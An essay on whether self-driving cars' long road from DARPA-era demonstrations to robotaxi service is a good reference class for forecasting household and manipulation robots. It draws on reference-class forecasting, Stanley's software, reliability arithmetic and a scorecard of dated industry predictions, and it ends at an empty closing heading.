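# Self-driving cars as a reference class for general-purpose robotics timelines

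## What a reference class is, and what is being forecast

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places that nobody has arranged for it, such as a stranger's kitchen or a shop's stockroom. Most of that work is manipulation, which means grasping, moving and altering objects through contact. Developers can already demonstrate robots that fold laundry or try to clean up an unfamiliar kitchen. How long it will take to get from these demonstrations to reliable robots is an open question, and many people answer it by pointing to self-driving cars.

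Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and had convincing demonstrations on public roads soon afterwards. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers under automated control, began operating at scale only in the mid-2020s, roughly fifteen years later. If robots are now at the stage self-driving cars had reached around 2010, the same interval puts dependable household robots at about 2040. This simple estimate could easily be wrong, since the delay may have had causes specific to cars, and running a household may be a much bigger job than driving a taxi. The estimate is an informal use of reference class forecasting, and research on that method is fairly clear about when it fails.

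### The inside view and the outside view

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky to the American defence research agency DARPA, set out the argument for this method. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes the author, style and plot, while distributional information includes how many copies novels usually sell. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable.

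Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of overruns. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each upset is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people judge that combined chance badly by intuition. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take instead of listing possible upsets. They called this the external approach, and it is now known as the outside view. A forecast built from the project's own details is called the inside view.

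In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he learned the difference. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the textbook would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet his own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

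Kahneman calls the accuracy of that second forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly how large the answer should be. The story also shows why a reference class should include failures, since a list of published textbooks would have given an estimate of seven to ten years and left out the 40% of teams that gave up.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, describes how the idea became a procedure for large public works. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, establishes the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread, without having to predict which problems will arise. For the British transport ministry, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this with the costs of 172 completed road projects. They calculated that a new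 road needs 15% added to its budget for an even chance of staying within the new total, and 32% for an 80% chance. A £100 million motorway budget therefore becomes £115 million or £132 million, depending on how much risk the ministry will accept.

Knowledge of the particular case still has a place. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average and moving towards the expert's own estimate, but only as far as experts of that kind have earned:

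forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such experts' past predictions and what happened. The forecast is the class average if r is zero, meaning the experts have shown no skill, and their own estimate if r is one, meaning they have always been right. Forecasting robots this way therefore draws on both how long driverless cars took and how well the people who built them predicted it.

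### What makes a class informative

Road building suits the method unusually well because there are 172 similar cases and everybody agrees on what a cost overrun is. Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other. He also grants that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, which have few precedents.

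Kahneman and Tversky saw the same difficulty, and one of their examples was the time a novel product needs to reach the market. They got around it by changing the quantity being compared. Two inventions may have nothing in common in absolute cost, but the percentage by which each overran its budget can still be compared, because it reflects how realistic the planning was. The equivalent here is to compare the interval from first convincing demonstration to paid service, or the ratio between the time developers promised and the time they took, rather than how hard driving and dishwashing are.

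That only works if the forecaster fixes the end points before looking at the dates. A car company may run a trial with an employee behind the wheel, then offer driverless rides to invited testers, then to anyone who pays, and then across a country. Years can separate these steps, so a forecaster who chooses among them afterwards can get a short or a long delay from the same history.

The driving record does worst on the number of cases. It looks like a sample of several companies, but those companies bought similar sensors and chips, read the same research, hired one another's engineers and answered to the same regulators. When outcomes move together, each extra case adds little. For n cases whose outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent cases that they are worth is

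n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For forecasting a different technology, the whole self-driving industry counts as little more than one observation. If the companies' outcomes had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, a figure chosen only for illustration, six companies would be equivalent to 1.2 independent observations, and a hundred would still be equivalent to less than 1.25.

People are bad at noticing how weak the evidence from a single case is, because one consistent story feels more solid than mixed evidence. Kahneman and Tversky asked subjects to predict students' class standing from their first-year grades. Subjects made about the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident when they had only the B. The long delay of the driverless car is also a single case, so people are likely to be too confident in a forecast based on it.

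Research on analogies supports the same conclusion. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), studied private-equity investment decisions and found that using a whole class of analogies worked better than using the few that a decision maker happened to know well. Green and Armstrong, in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), had experts predict decisions in eight real conflicts. Unaided, the experts were right 32% of the time, hardly better than chance. When they listed analogies and rated their similarity in a set format, they were right 46% of the time. Those who could think of at least two analogies and knew the closest one firsthand were right 60% of the time. These figures are for conflicts and do not carry over to technologies, but they give no support to forecasting from one favourite precedent.

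The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the objection further in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Students' past homework predicts their next homework because each new assignment is another draw "from the same barrel". When cases differ in their inner workings, he argues, they are not draws from the same barrel, and each side picks the precedent that suits it. His earlier dialogue, *The Outside View’s Domain*, recommends reasoning about causes in such cases, though one of its speakers fairly replies that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available.

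Both points apply to robots. One technology can show that a long delay is possible and, when studied closely, what caused it, but it can't supply a probability as 172 roads can. The causes of delay in self-driving therefore matter at least as much as the dates, because we can check directly whether the same causes apply to robots.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

"Self-driving" covers several different machines. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the upper levels matter here. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must always watch the road and remains responsible. At level 3 the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car handles everything within set limits on where and when it drives, including bringing itself to a safe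 stop when something goes wrong, so nobody needs to take over. Level 5 is the same ability without those limits.

A robotaxi with no one at the wheel is a level 4 vehicle. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it is designed to work. One company's level 4 domain might be a few dry suburban streets by day, and another's a whole city, including its motorways, at night. A forecaster therefore learns very little from the level alone, especially since a level 2 car may operate on almost any road in the country because its owner makes up for whatever it cannot do.

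"Driverless" here means that no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving or stopping it. People may still be involved remotely. In remote assistance, a worker responds to a request from the vehicle or suggests a path, but the vehicle controls its own motion. In teleoperation, the remote worker controls the motion directly. The same distinctions apply to robots. A welding arm in a factory cage works without human help, but only within a few square metres that engineers arranged for it.

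### How a learned policy drives a car or moves an arm

A policy is the function that turns what a machine senses into what it does. In a learned policy, that function is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. According to Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the standard method for manipulation is to train the network to map sensor readings to control targets by imitating human demonstrations.

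For an arm, this means people first steer it through a task many times, often by teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the movements they chose. Training adjusts the network until, given the recorded images and joint angles, it outputs movements close to the ones people chose. The arm then runs in a loop in which the cameras capture an image, the network outputs target positions for the joints and gripper, and motors move the arm there.

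A car can work in the same way, using a system that trains on recordings of human driving and outputs either a steering angle and acceleration or a short path for the next few seconds. Engineers call a single trained system that covers everything from sensor input to motion an end-to-end policy. The older and more common design for driverless cars has separate stages for recognising objects, predicting where they will go, and planning a route between them, and it may use learning for only part of this work.

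Robots trained by imitation are prone to compounding errors. If the gripper drifts a centimetre away from any path that people demonstrated, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, so the next movement is slightly worse, and the image after that is even less familiar. Agia lists these errors, along with the variety of real places, among the reasons why a policy's demonstrated capability, such as folding a shirt in a video, is a poor guide to its reliability.

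### Four outcomes

Forecasts about cars and robots can be compared only once success is clearly defined. Four outcomes are enough for this, two for cars and two for robots.

| Outcome | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless service in one city | Any member of the public can buy a ride, on ordinary days, in a driverless car | An employee on board stands ready to brake, or only invited testers may ride |
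| A driverless service at national scale | The same is true in most of a country's large cities, in the weather those cities have | Companies serve a handful of favourable cities |
| A robot that does one paid task | Customers keep paying for one manipulation task on their own premises | Customers must rebuild the premises around the robot, or a distant worker moves the arm |
| A robot that runs a household | The robot does the ordinary housework of an ordinary home for months on standing instructions | The robot does a few chores on command, or a person regularly has to step in |

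All four outcomes allow remote assistance but not routine teleoperation. The two robot outcomes follow descriptions that Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine's household robot gets its instructions once (dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays, a weekly check about the shopping) and then keeps working for six months or a year.

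The rows do not match up neatly. A robotaxi does a single task in an enormous range of situations. A robot that folds towels in one hotel laundry also does a single task, but in far fewer situations, while a household robot has dozens of tasks and a different building for every customer. Even if the car's fifteen years were typical of some kind of robot, the towel-folding robot could well arrive sooner than that and the household robot later. Levine hopes for a useful single-task robot within a year or two of the interview, and his median for the household robot is five years, which means 2030. He also says that he thinks less about when the work will be finished than about when robots in real use will begin to improve from their own experience, which is a third date. An optimist who says "two years" and a sceptic who says "fifteen" may not disagree, because they may be forecasting different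 milestones.

Where they do disagree, one side claims that robots will repeat the car's long delay between demonstration and dependable service. The computer scientist Jason Corso (2026) comes close to this claim in *Beyond the CES hype* when he warns that the path to home robots is longer and more complex than the demonstrations suggest. Levine claims instead that robots start from much better technology than cars had in 2009, and that their mistakes do less harm and are easier to correct. But he also told Patel that manipulation is in some ways much harder than driving.

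## The DARPA challenges and Google's first routes, 2004 to 2014

Counting from the start of Google's project in 2009 gives a delay of about fifteen years, but vehicles had driven themselves on roads long before then. In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Navlab, a van that could steer itself slowly along a road. A year later the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a Mercedes van driving itself at nearly 100 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while the people on board worked the pedals. Counting from these earlier vehicles gives a delay of roughly thirty to forty years.

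The case for starting later is that a human sat at the wheel of these vehicles and corrected them. Between 2004 and 2010, cars quickly went from performing very poorly to finishing long, difficult routes without any correction.

### Three races in less than four years

The US Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA decided that a public race with a million-dollar prize was the quickest way to make progress. In the first race, in March 2004, each vehicle had ten hours to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody on board. Teams learned the route two hours before the start and could not help their vehicles once the race began.

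No vehicle came close to finishing the 2004 course. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each attempt ended. Four vehicles failed in or just outside the starting area, including one that circled the wrong way and a high school's entry that hit a wall. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, at 7.4 miles, before it veered off a mountain switchback and got stuck on an embankment.

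DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again nineteen months later, over 132 miles. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), 22 of the 23 starters beat the best distance of 2004. Five finished, four of them within ten hours. A Stanford University team won with Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg it had converted.

In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city on a former air base in California. *Champion Robot Car Declared* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) reported that this event was far more complex than the desert races. Vehicles had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions among human drivers. They also had to obey California's traffic laws (New Electronics, *‘Boss’ wins Urban Challenge*). Six of the eleven finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon won with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that finished about 20 minutes ahead of Stanford's new car, according to the trade magazine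 Electronic Design.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets on an air base |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15, of which 2 withdrew | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes, at 19.1 mph | Just over 4 hours, at about 14 mph |
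| Moving traffic | None | None | 30 cars with professional drivers, plus the other robots |
| Advance information | Route, 2 hours before | Route, 2 hours before | Map, 2 days before; list of checkpoints, 5 minutes before |

The distances driven probably exaggerate how much the vehicles improved between 2004 and 2005. The 2004 course reached steep mountain roads within its first eight miles, and the four leading vehicles all stopped between miles 5 and 8. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed, and its worst stretch, a narrow descent called Beer Bottle Pass with a sheer drop on one side, came at the end. An equally capable vehicle would therefore have got farther in 2005. But five vehicles got down the pass, which is hard to explain unless the vehicles had improved a lot.

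### What changed between 2004 and 2005

Better vehicles contributed little to the improvement. Before both desert races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically manage the whole course. The Stanford team decided to treat the race as a software problem. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the team's software, an early example of the design with separate stages for sensing, mapping and planning.

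Five lasers on Stanley's roof pointed forwards and down at different angles, and each swept a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved, these lines built up a 3D point cloud. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if it contained two nearby points at clearly different heights. It marked squares with readings but no such pair as drivable, and squares with no readings as unknown.

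In the team's tests, this rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles because the car's sensors couldn't measure its tilt exactly as it pitched and rolled on rough tracks. At 30 metres, a half-degree error in tilt moves a point by about 26 centimetres, which is enough for the rule to mark a flat road as an obstacle. Sensors precise enough to avoid the error would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

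Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error had a pattern. Two readings from almost the same moment share nearly the same tilt error, so their difference in height is reliable. Readings from further apart in time are less reliable because the error has had time to drift. They therefore replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, which marks an obstacle only if

P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

Here z₁ and z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle, and α is a confidence threshold. The calculation assumes the variance of the height difference grows in proportion to the time between the readings. A large difference between readings taken far apart in time may therefore be weaker evidence of an obstacle than a small difference between readings taken at the same instant.

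The team set the rule's values for δ, α and the rate of drift using data from a human driver. Someone drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles. A learning algorithm then adjusted the values to fit the labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground the software mistook for obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of off-road ground it marked as obstacles hardly changed.

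Stanley's lasers could map obstacles only out to about 22 metres, which limited the car to 25 mph, and the team thought it would need 35. A camera could see much farther, but the colour of a desert track changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens. During the race, the software therefore learned the colours of the ground just ahead that the laser map showed to be drivable, then looked for the same colours in the camera image up to 70 metres away. It adapted in less than a second when the car drove from pavement onto grass. Stanley used the camera results only to choose its speed, not to steer. Without them, it would have finished about eleven minutes later, possibly in second place.

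Stanley estimated its position with a statistical filter that combined satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel speeds 100 times a second. The filter weighted each source by how reliable it was at that moment, and could keep the car on course for two minutes without a satellite signal.

The car also needed testing. The team measured the average distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to intervene. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. In the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, nobody had to intervene.

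Even so, a new fault appeared during the race. The laser data stream stalled 17 times, mostly between miles 22 and 35, which put obstacles on the map that weren't there. Stanley swerved sharply four times and once drove up onto the bank beside the track, but the bank happened to be drivable. The same fault could have ended Stanley's race on Beer Bottle Pass, where the team estimated that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places.

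### What the courses left out

The only moving objects on the desert courses were the robots and the official vehicles following them. When one robot caught up with another, DARPA paused the slower one so that the faster one could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

The 2007 event added traffic, which required a new kind of software. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) explains that Boss had 17 sensors and kept a list of every moving vehicle around it. It stored each vehicle as a rectangle with a velocity and predicted its position over the next few seconds. At a junction, Boss worked out which vehicle had arrived first, then waited until the way was clear and likely to stay clear while it crossed. If the normal planner couldn't find a way forward, a slower and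 more flexible one took over.

The streets were still much simpler than those of a real city. They had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights, and the robots never had to exceed 30 mph. The other cars were reinforced and driven by professionals, who had radios and knew they were driving beside robots. The final took one day, with no snow or heavy rain. Boss's tracking software could even discard anything it detected too far from a road, a reasonable shortcut on an air base that would be dangerous near a playground.

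Vehicles also failed in ways that no taxi company could accept. DARPA recorded that officials had removed almost half the finalists by mid-morning. They stopped one truck moments before it drove into a building, and another vehicle had pulled off the road into a carport. Cornell's and MIT's cars collided at low speed, and both carried on. In eight days of qualifying runs, a robot hit a traffic car only once, which DARPA took as evidence of how far the teams had come. That seems fair for a research contest, but a city would find that collision rate alarming.

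### Google's ten routes

In early 2009 Google hired several of the people who had worked on these cars. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, ran the new project, and Chris Urmson, who had been technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team, joined him. The company whose record dominates the history of robotaxis therefore drew directly on people from the contests, which is one reason to treat that history as a single case.

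The project had two early goals. The first, according to X, the research laboratory where the project was developed, was to drive more than 100,000 miles on public roads under automated control. The second was to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each without any human intervention. Google's founders set the engineers this challenge, according to *In the driver's seat* (2020) by Waymo, the company that the project became. The routes included the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe.

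The team finished its first route in December 2009 and its last in mid-2010, about a year and a half after the challenge began. When Google made the project public in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles. On those drives, a trained operator sat in the driver's seat and an engineer beside them watched the software, eWeek reported in *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. The ten routes total 1,000 miles, less than 1% of the 140,000.

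Unlike the races, these drives included ordinary traffic, pedestrians and some notoriously difficult streets, so they answered several objections to the 2007 event. Even so, Thrun estimated that deployment was more than eight years away (Robohub, *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads*, 2010).

Riding in the cars could make people more hopeful. In 2013 or 2014 (his accounts differ), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who later led Tesla's work on automated driving, rode around Palo Alto for about half an hour with a friend who worked on the project. The car made no mistakes and nobody had to intervene, so Karpathy concluded that self-driving cars were about to arrive. He now tells the story as a warning against relying too much on demonstrations.

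### The robots that fell over

DARPA later tried the same approach with manipulation in its Robotics Challenge, which Gill Pratt led from 2012 to 2015. It followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, which had shown how little robots could do in a damaged building. In the final, each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, perform a surprise task, get across or through rubble, and climb stairs.

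Twenty-three teams competed in the final, and three completed all eight tasks. The fastest, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it avoided much of the risk of walking. Many of the other robots fell while getting out of the vehicle, opening the door or crossing the rubble, and videos of the falls became better known than the winning run. Only one robot that fell got up without help.

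Three of 23 robots finished in 2015, compared with five of 23 cars in the 2005 desert race, but the 2015 rules allowed far more human help. Operators in another building watched through the robot's sensors and sent it instructions throughout, over a connection that DARPA deliberately made slow and unreliable. Depending on the team and the task, this ranged from remote assistance to something near teleoperation. The cars in the desert got no such help, so the robots of 2015 had not yet matched what Stanley did ten years earlier. If robots are now where cars were in 2010, they therefore reached that stage well after 2015.

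The robots' job was also harder in two ways. A confused car can usually stop and wait, but a two-legged robot that loses its balance mid-step falls and may break. The robots also had to show eight different skills, mostly once each, while the desert race tested one skill for 132 miles. Learning to turn a valve may not help a robot climb stairs, so progress on one task improved the total score less than progress on finding the road improved Stanley's performance.

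### What a successful demonstration measures

Short trials are good for comparing systems but much worse for estimating how reliable the better one is. Before the 2005 race, DARPA visited 118 teams and had each vehicle drive a course of about 200 metres three times. The results correlated well with performance in the race, which was about a thousand times as long. But in the qualifying event after these visits, 23 of the 43 teams finished a 2.5-mile course at least once, and only five vehicles then completed the 132-mile race.

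A simple model shows why. Suppose that a car fails at random, on average once every m miles. Its chance of driving d miles without a failure is then

chance of success = e^(−d/m)

In December 2004 Stanley failed once per mile, which would have given it practically no chance of finishing the 132-mile race. By July 2005 it failed once every 20 miles, and its chance was still only about 1 in 700. Another tenfold improvement, to one failure every 200 miles, would raise the chance to 52%. These figures are rough because real failures cluster in difficult places, but they explain much of why the success of 2005 looked so sudden. The cars had been improving steadily for months, but most of that progress was hard to see until they were reliable enough to finish the race.

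The same formula shows that a car can give a good demonstration without being very reliable. A car that needs help once every 100 miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a 100-mile route without help. A team that can keep trying should complete ten such routes in about 27 attempts. If Karpathy's ride covered 15 miles, the same car would have had an 86% chance of completing it without help. Stanley's 418 miles without a failure were a much longer test than most demonstrations, but they support 95% confidence only that the average distance between failures was more than about 140 miles.

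These calculations also apply only to the conditions of the test. No number of dry miles on a closed road can show how often a car will fail in heavy rain or near a school. DARPA used more than 200 staff in the last two weeks of the 2005 event, including crews who followed every vehicle with an emergency stop switch. A demonstration under these conditions can show that a task is possible, which many people reasonably doubted in 2004, but it doesn't show the cost of doing the task every day without the crew.

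A taxi fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover 150,000 miles in a day, more than Google's cars had logged in total by October 2010. At one failure per 100 miles, which was good enough for the ten routes, the fleet would have 1,500 failures a day. If the cars were a hundred times more reliable, there would still be 15 failures a day, with nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

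## Forecasts of driverless cars and how they turned out

In September 2012 California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law allowing driverless car tests on the state's roads. Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who was pushing the project, told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. According to Mountain View Voice (2012), he also said that the cars had gone only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, that this wasn't good enough, and that drivers still had to take over in construction zones. At a rate of one such intervention every 50,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drove 150 miles a day would have three dangerous failures a day. Brin knew roughly how much the cars had to improve, and he still expected them to be ready within five years.

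It took eight. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

### Eleven dated forecasts

Dividing the delay by the length of the original promise puts long and short forecasts on one scale:

slip = years late ÷ years promised

A slip of zero means on time, 100% means the wait was twice as long as promised, and a negative slip means early. Kahneman's curriculum team expected to need two years and took eight, a slip of 300%.

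Most of the statements below by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Chris Urmson appear on the blog of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-robot maker iRobot. In a May 2019 post, Brooks and his readers traded quotations from both men and argued about what the two had promised. In the table, a deadline such as "2017" means the end of that year, and a forecast whose month is unknown is dated to the middle of its year. For promises still unmet on 1 July 2026, lateness is counted up to that day and is therefore a minimum.

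| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | People can experience driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Public service in one suburb, October 2020 | 60% |
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Not by mid-2026 | 340% or more |
| Ford, August 2016 | A level 4 car in commercial ride-hailing, in high volume | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 | Never arrived |
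| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | 2019 | Not by mid-2026 | 350% or more |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | GM disbanded its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024 | Never arrived |
| Urmson, March 2019 | Tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years | 2024 | Waymo, the leading US operator, had about 1,500 in May 2025 | 45% or more |
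| Urmson, April 2019 | Small-scale deployments within five years | 2024 | October 2020 | −70% |
| Musk, April 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None at the end of 2020, and nothing close to a million by mid-2026 | 320% or more |
| Musk, July 2020 | Level 5 automation | 2020 | No company claimed to have it in January 2026 | 1,000% or more |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | 2025 | In November he cut the target to about 60 | Withdrawn |
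| Waymo, February 2026 | More than one million paid rides a week | 2026 | Perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 in September 2026 | Undecided |

Nine of these forecasts have a settled result or a minimum slip, and their median slip is 340%. Musk made four of the nine, and without his forecasts the median drops to 60%. The same delay also gives a larger percentage when the forecast was short. Musk gave himself six months to reach level 5, so each further year of delay adds 200 percentage points. Ford and General Motors can't be included in any average because they gave up, like the 40% of curriculum teams that never finished.

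Carmakers made many similar promises at about the same time. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, revisited 21 industry forecasts he had saved in March 2017. Twelve had already expired without coming true, and three more were due in 2021. By January 2026 he counted 20 forecasts, and he judged that all 18 that had fallen due had failed. Brooks is a strict judge, as his treatment of Waymo shows, but even a lenient one would fail most of them. They are still weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail in general, because they came from companies that were not fully independent of one another.

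### What counts as arrival

The 60% figure for Brin's slip counts service in one suburb as the arrival of driverless cars. Waymo was aiming for only about 100 rides a week there by the end of 2020. It operated in five cities by August 2025 and in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that eight weeks later the company was adding that area across five of its markets within a week. Waymo is still well short of serving most large American cities.

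The next table shows four early forecasts, recalculated for each of these milestones. Ford's row treats the company's target as a forecast for the whole industry, so Waymo's progress counts towards it. Sebastian Thrun's row uses his 2010 estimate of more than eight years.

| Forecast | One district (October 2020) | Five cities (August 2025) | Most large US cities (not yet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun, 2010: eight years | 25% | 85% | 95% or more |
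| Brin, 2012: five years | 60% | 155% | 175% or more |
| Brin, 2012: ten years | −20% | 30% | 35% or more |
| Ford, 2016: by 2021 | −25% | 65% | 80% or more |

Brin has two rows because he made two forecasts that day. He predicted that people could "experience" the cars in five years and that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. Whether Google looks wildly optimistic depends on which forecast is compared with which milestone. The five-year forecast slipped by at least 175% if the milestone is service in most large cities, but the cars arrived two years early if the ten-year forecast is compared with service in Chandler. By 2019, Waymo was also letting about 400 approved people try its Phoenix service, usually with a safety driver, which could well count as "experiencing" the cars.

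Service in five cities seems the fairest of the three milestones for an ordinary customer, since service in one suburb is close to an extended trial. By that measure, all four forecasts were too early, and the actual wait was 30% to 155% longer than forecast.

### Waymo's million rides a week

In a television interview in February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company aimed to pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal covered the interview in *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬*. Waymo was then giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, after roughly fourfold growth in 2025, and needed to grow by about 9% a month to meet the target.

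California is the only state with a precise public count of rides, because its regulator publishes one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from this data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was a record, but only about 8% above the weekly figure for April, which is less growth in five months than the target required each month. After several safety incidents, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months from May, which probably reduced its ridership.

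The national total has to be estimated. In August 2025, about 71% of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If California still had 71% of the rides, the national total would be about 500,000 a week. If its share had fallen to half, the total would be about 715,000. Herger's title raises the possibility of four million trips a month, or about 930,000 a week. That would put California's share at 38%, a steep fall in one year, especially since Tampa and Denver opened only on the day he published. A total between 500,000 and 700,000 is more plausible, and at that level Waymo would probably miss its target.

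If Waymo falls short, its error would still be much smaller than most of those in the first table. It was forecasting the growth of a service that already had customers, and even the low estimate is half of what it promised.

### The forecasters who came closer

At the CES trade show in January 2017, Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, who had run DARPA's Robotics Challenge, said that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to level 5. He thought it likely that several manufacturers would have level 4 vehicles in specific places "within a decade", and that it would take decades for such vehicles to make up a significant share of the cars in America. The institute published his speech as *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017).

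Waymo's Chandler service began less than four years later, so Pratt's forecast had a slip of about −60%. This does not make him wrong, because "within a decade" is an outer limit. Any year up to 2027 would have satisfied the forecast, but it was useful because he gave separate dates for a car that can drive in some places, a car that can drive everywhere and a country full of such cars. Most of his competitors did not distinguish between the three.

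Brooks took a bigger risk. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018) he argued that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He attached years to dozens of milestones and promised to score himself every January until 2050. Most of his driving forecasts took the form "no earlier than" a given year:

| Milestone | Brooks's date | Result |
|---|---|---|
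| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Correct: Waymo had five cities in 2025 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly correct |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No sign of it, so probably too optimistic |

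His record is good, and he said these things when much of the industry expected success by 2021. But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the milestone comes early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every milestone would have a perfect score until the first one happened, so a run of correct forecasts is less impressive than it looks.

On an ordinary reading, Brooks failed that test with his taxi forecast for 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. That is a slip of −57%, about the same size as Brin's error in the opposite direction. Brooks does not accept that he was wrong. He puts the case in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because remote workers help Waymo's cars out of difficulty and the cars often will not stop exactly where he wants.

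His objection about the stopping places is fair, since he had specified arbitrary ones. The objection about remote help is weaker. In May 2019 he listed three conditions for an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, members of the public choosing the destination and paying, and regular streets with ordinary traffic. The Chandler service met all three in October 2020, but he rejected it three months later because Waymo still had remote overseers. His three conditions did not exclude them, although he had earlier ruled out cars that a human operated from a distance. In mid-2026 he changed his mind and agreed to count taxis with remote help towards his forecast of 50 cities, so they should count in San Francisco too.

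Brooks's date for the first restricted taxi service in a major city is also uncertain, because he printed "no earlier than 2022" in the 2021 scorecard but 2021 in his 2026 tables. The difference matters little if Chandler counts, since Waymo was running there before either year, but Chandler is a suburb and a reasonable judge could exclude it.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

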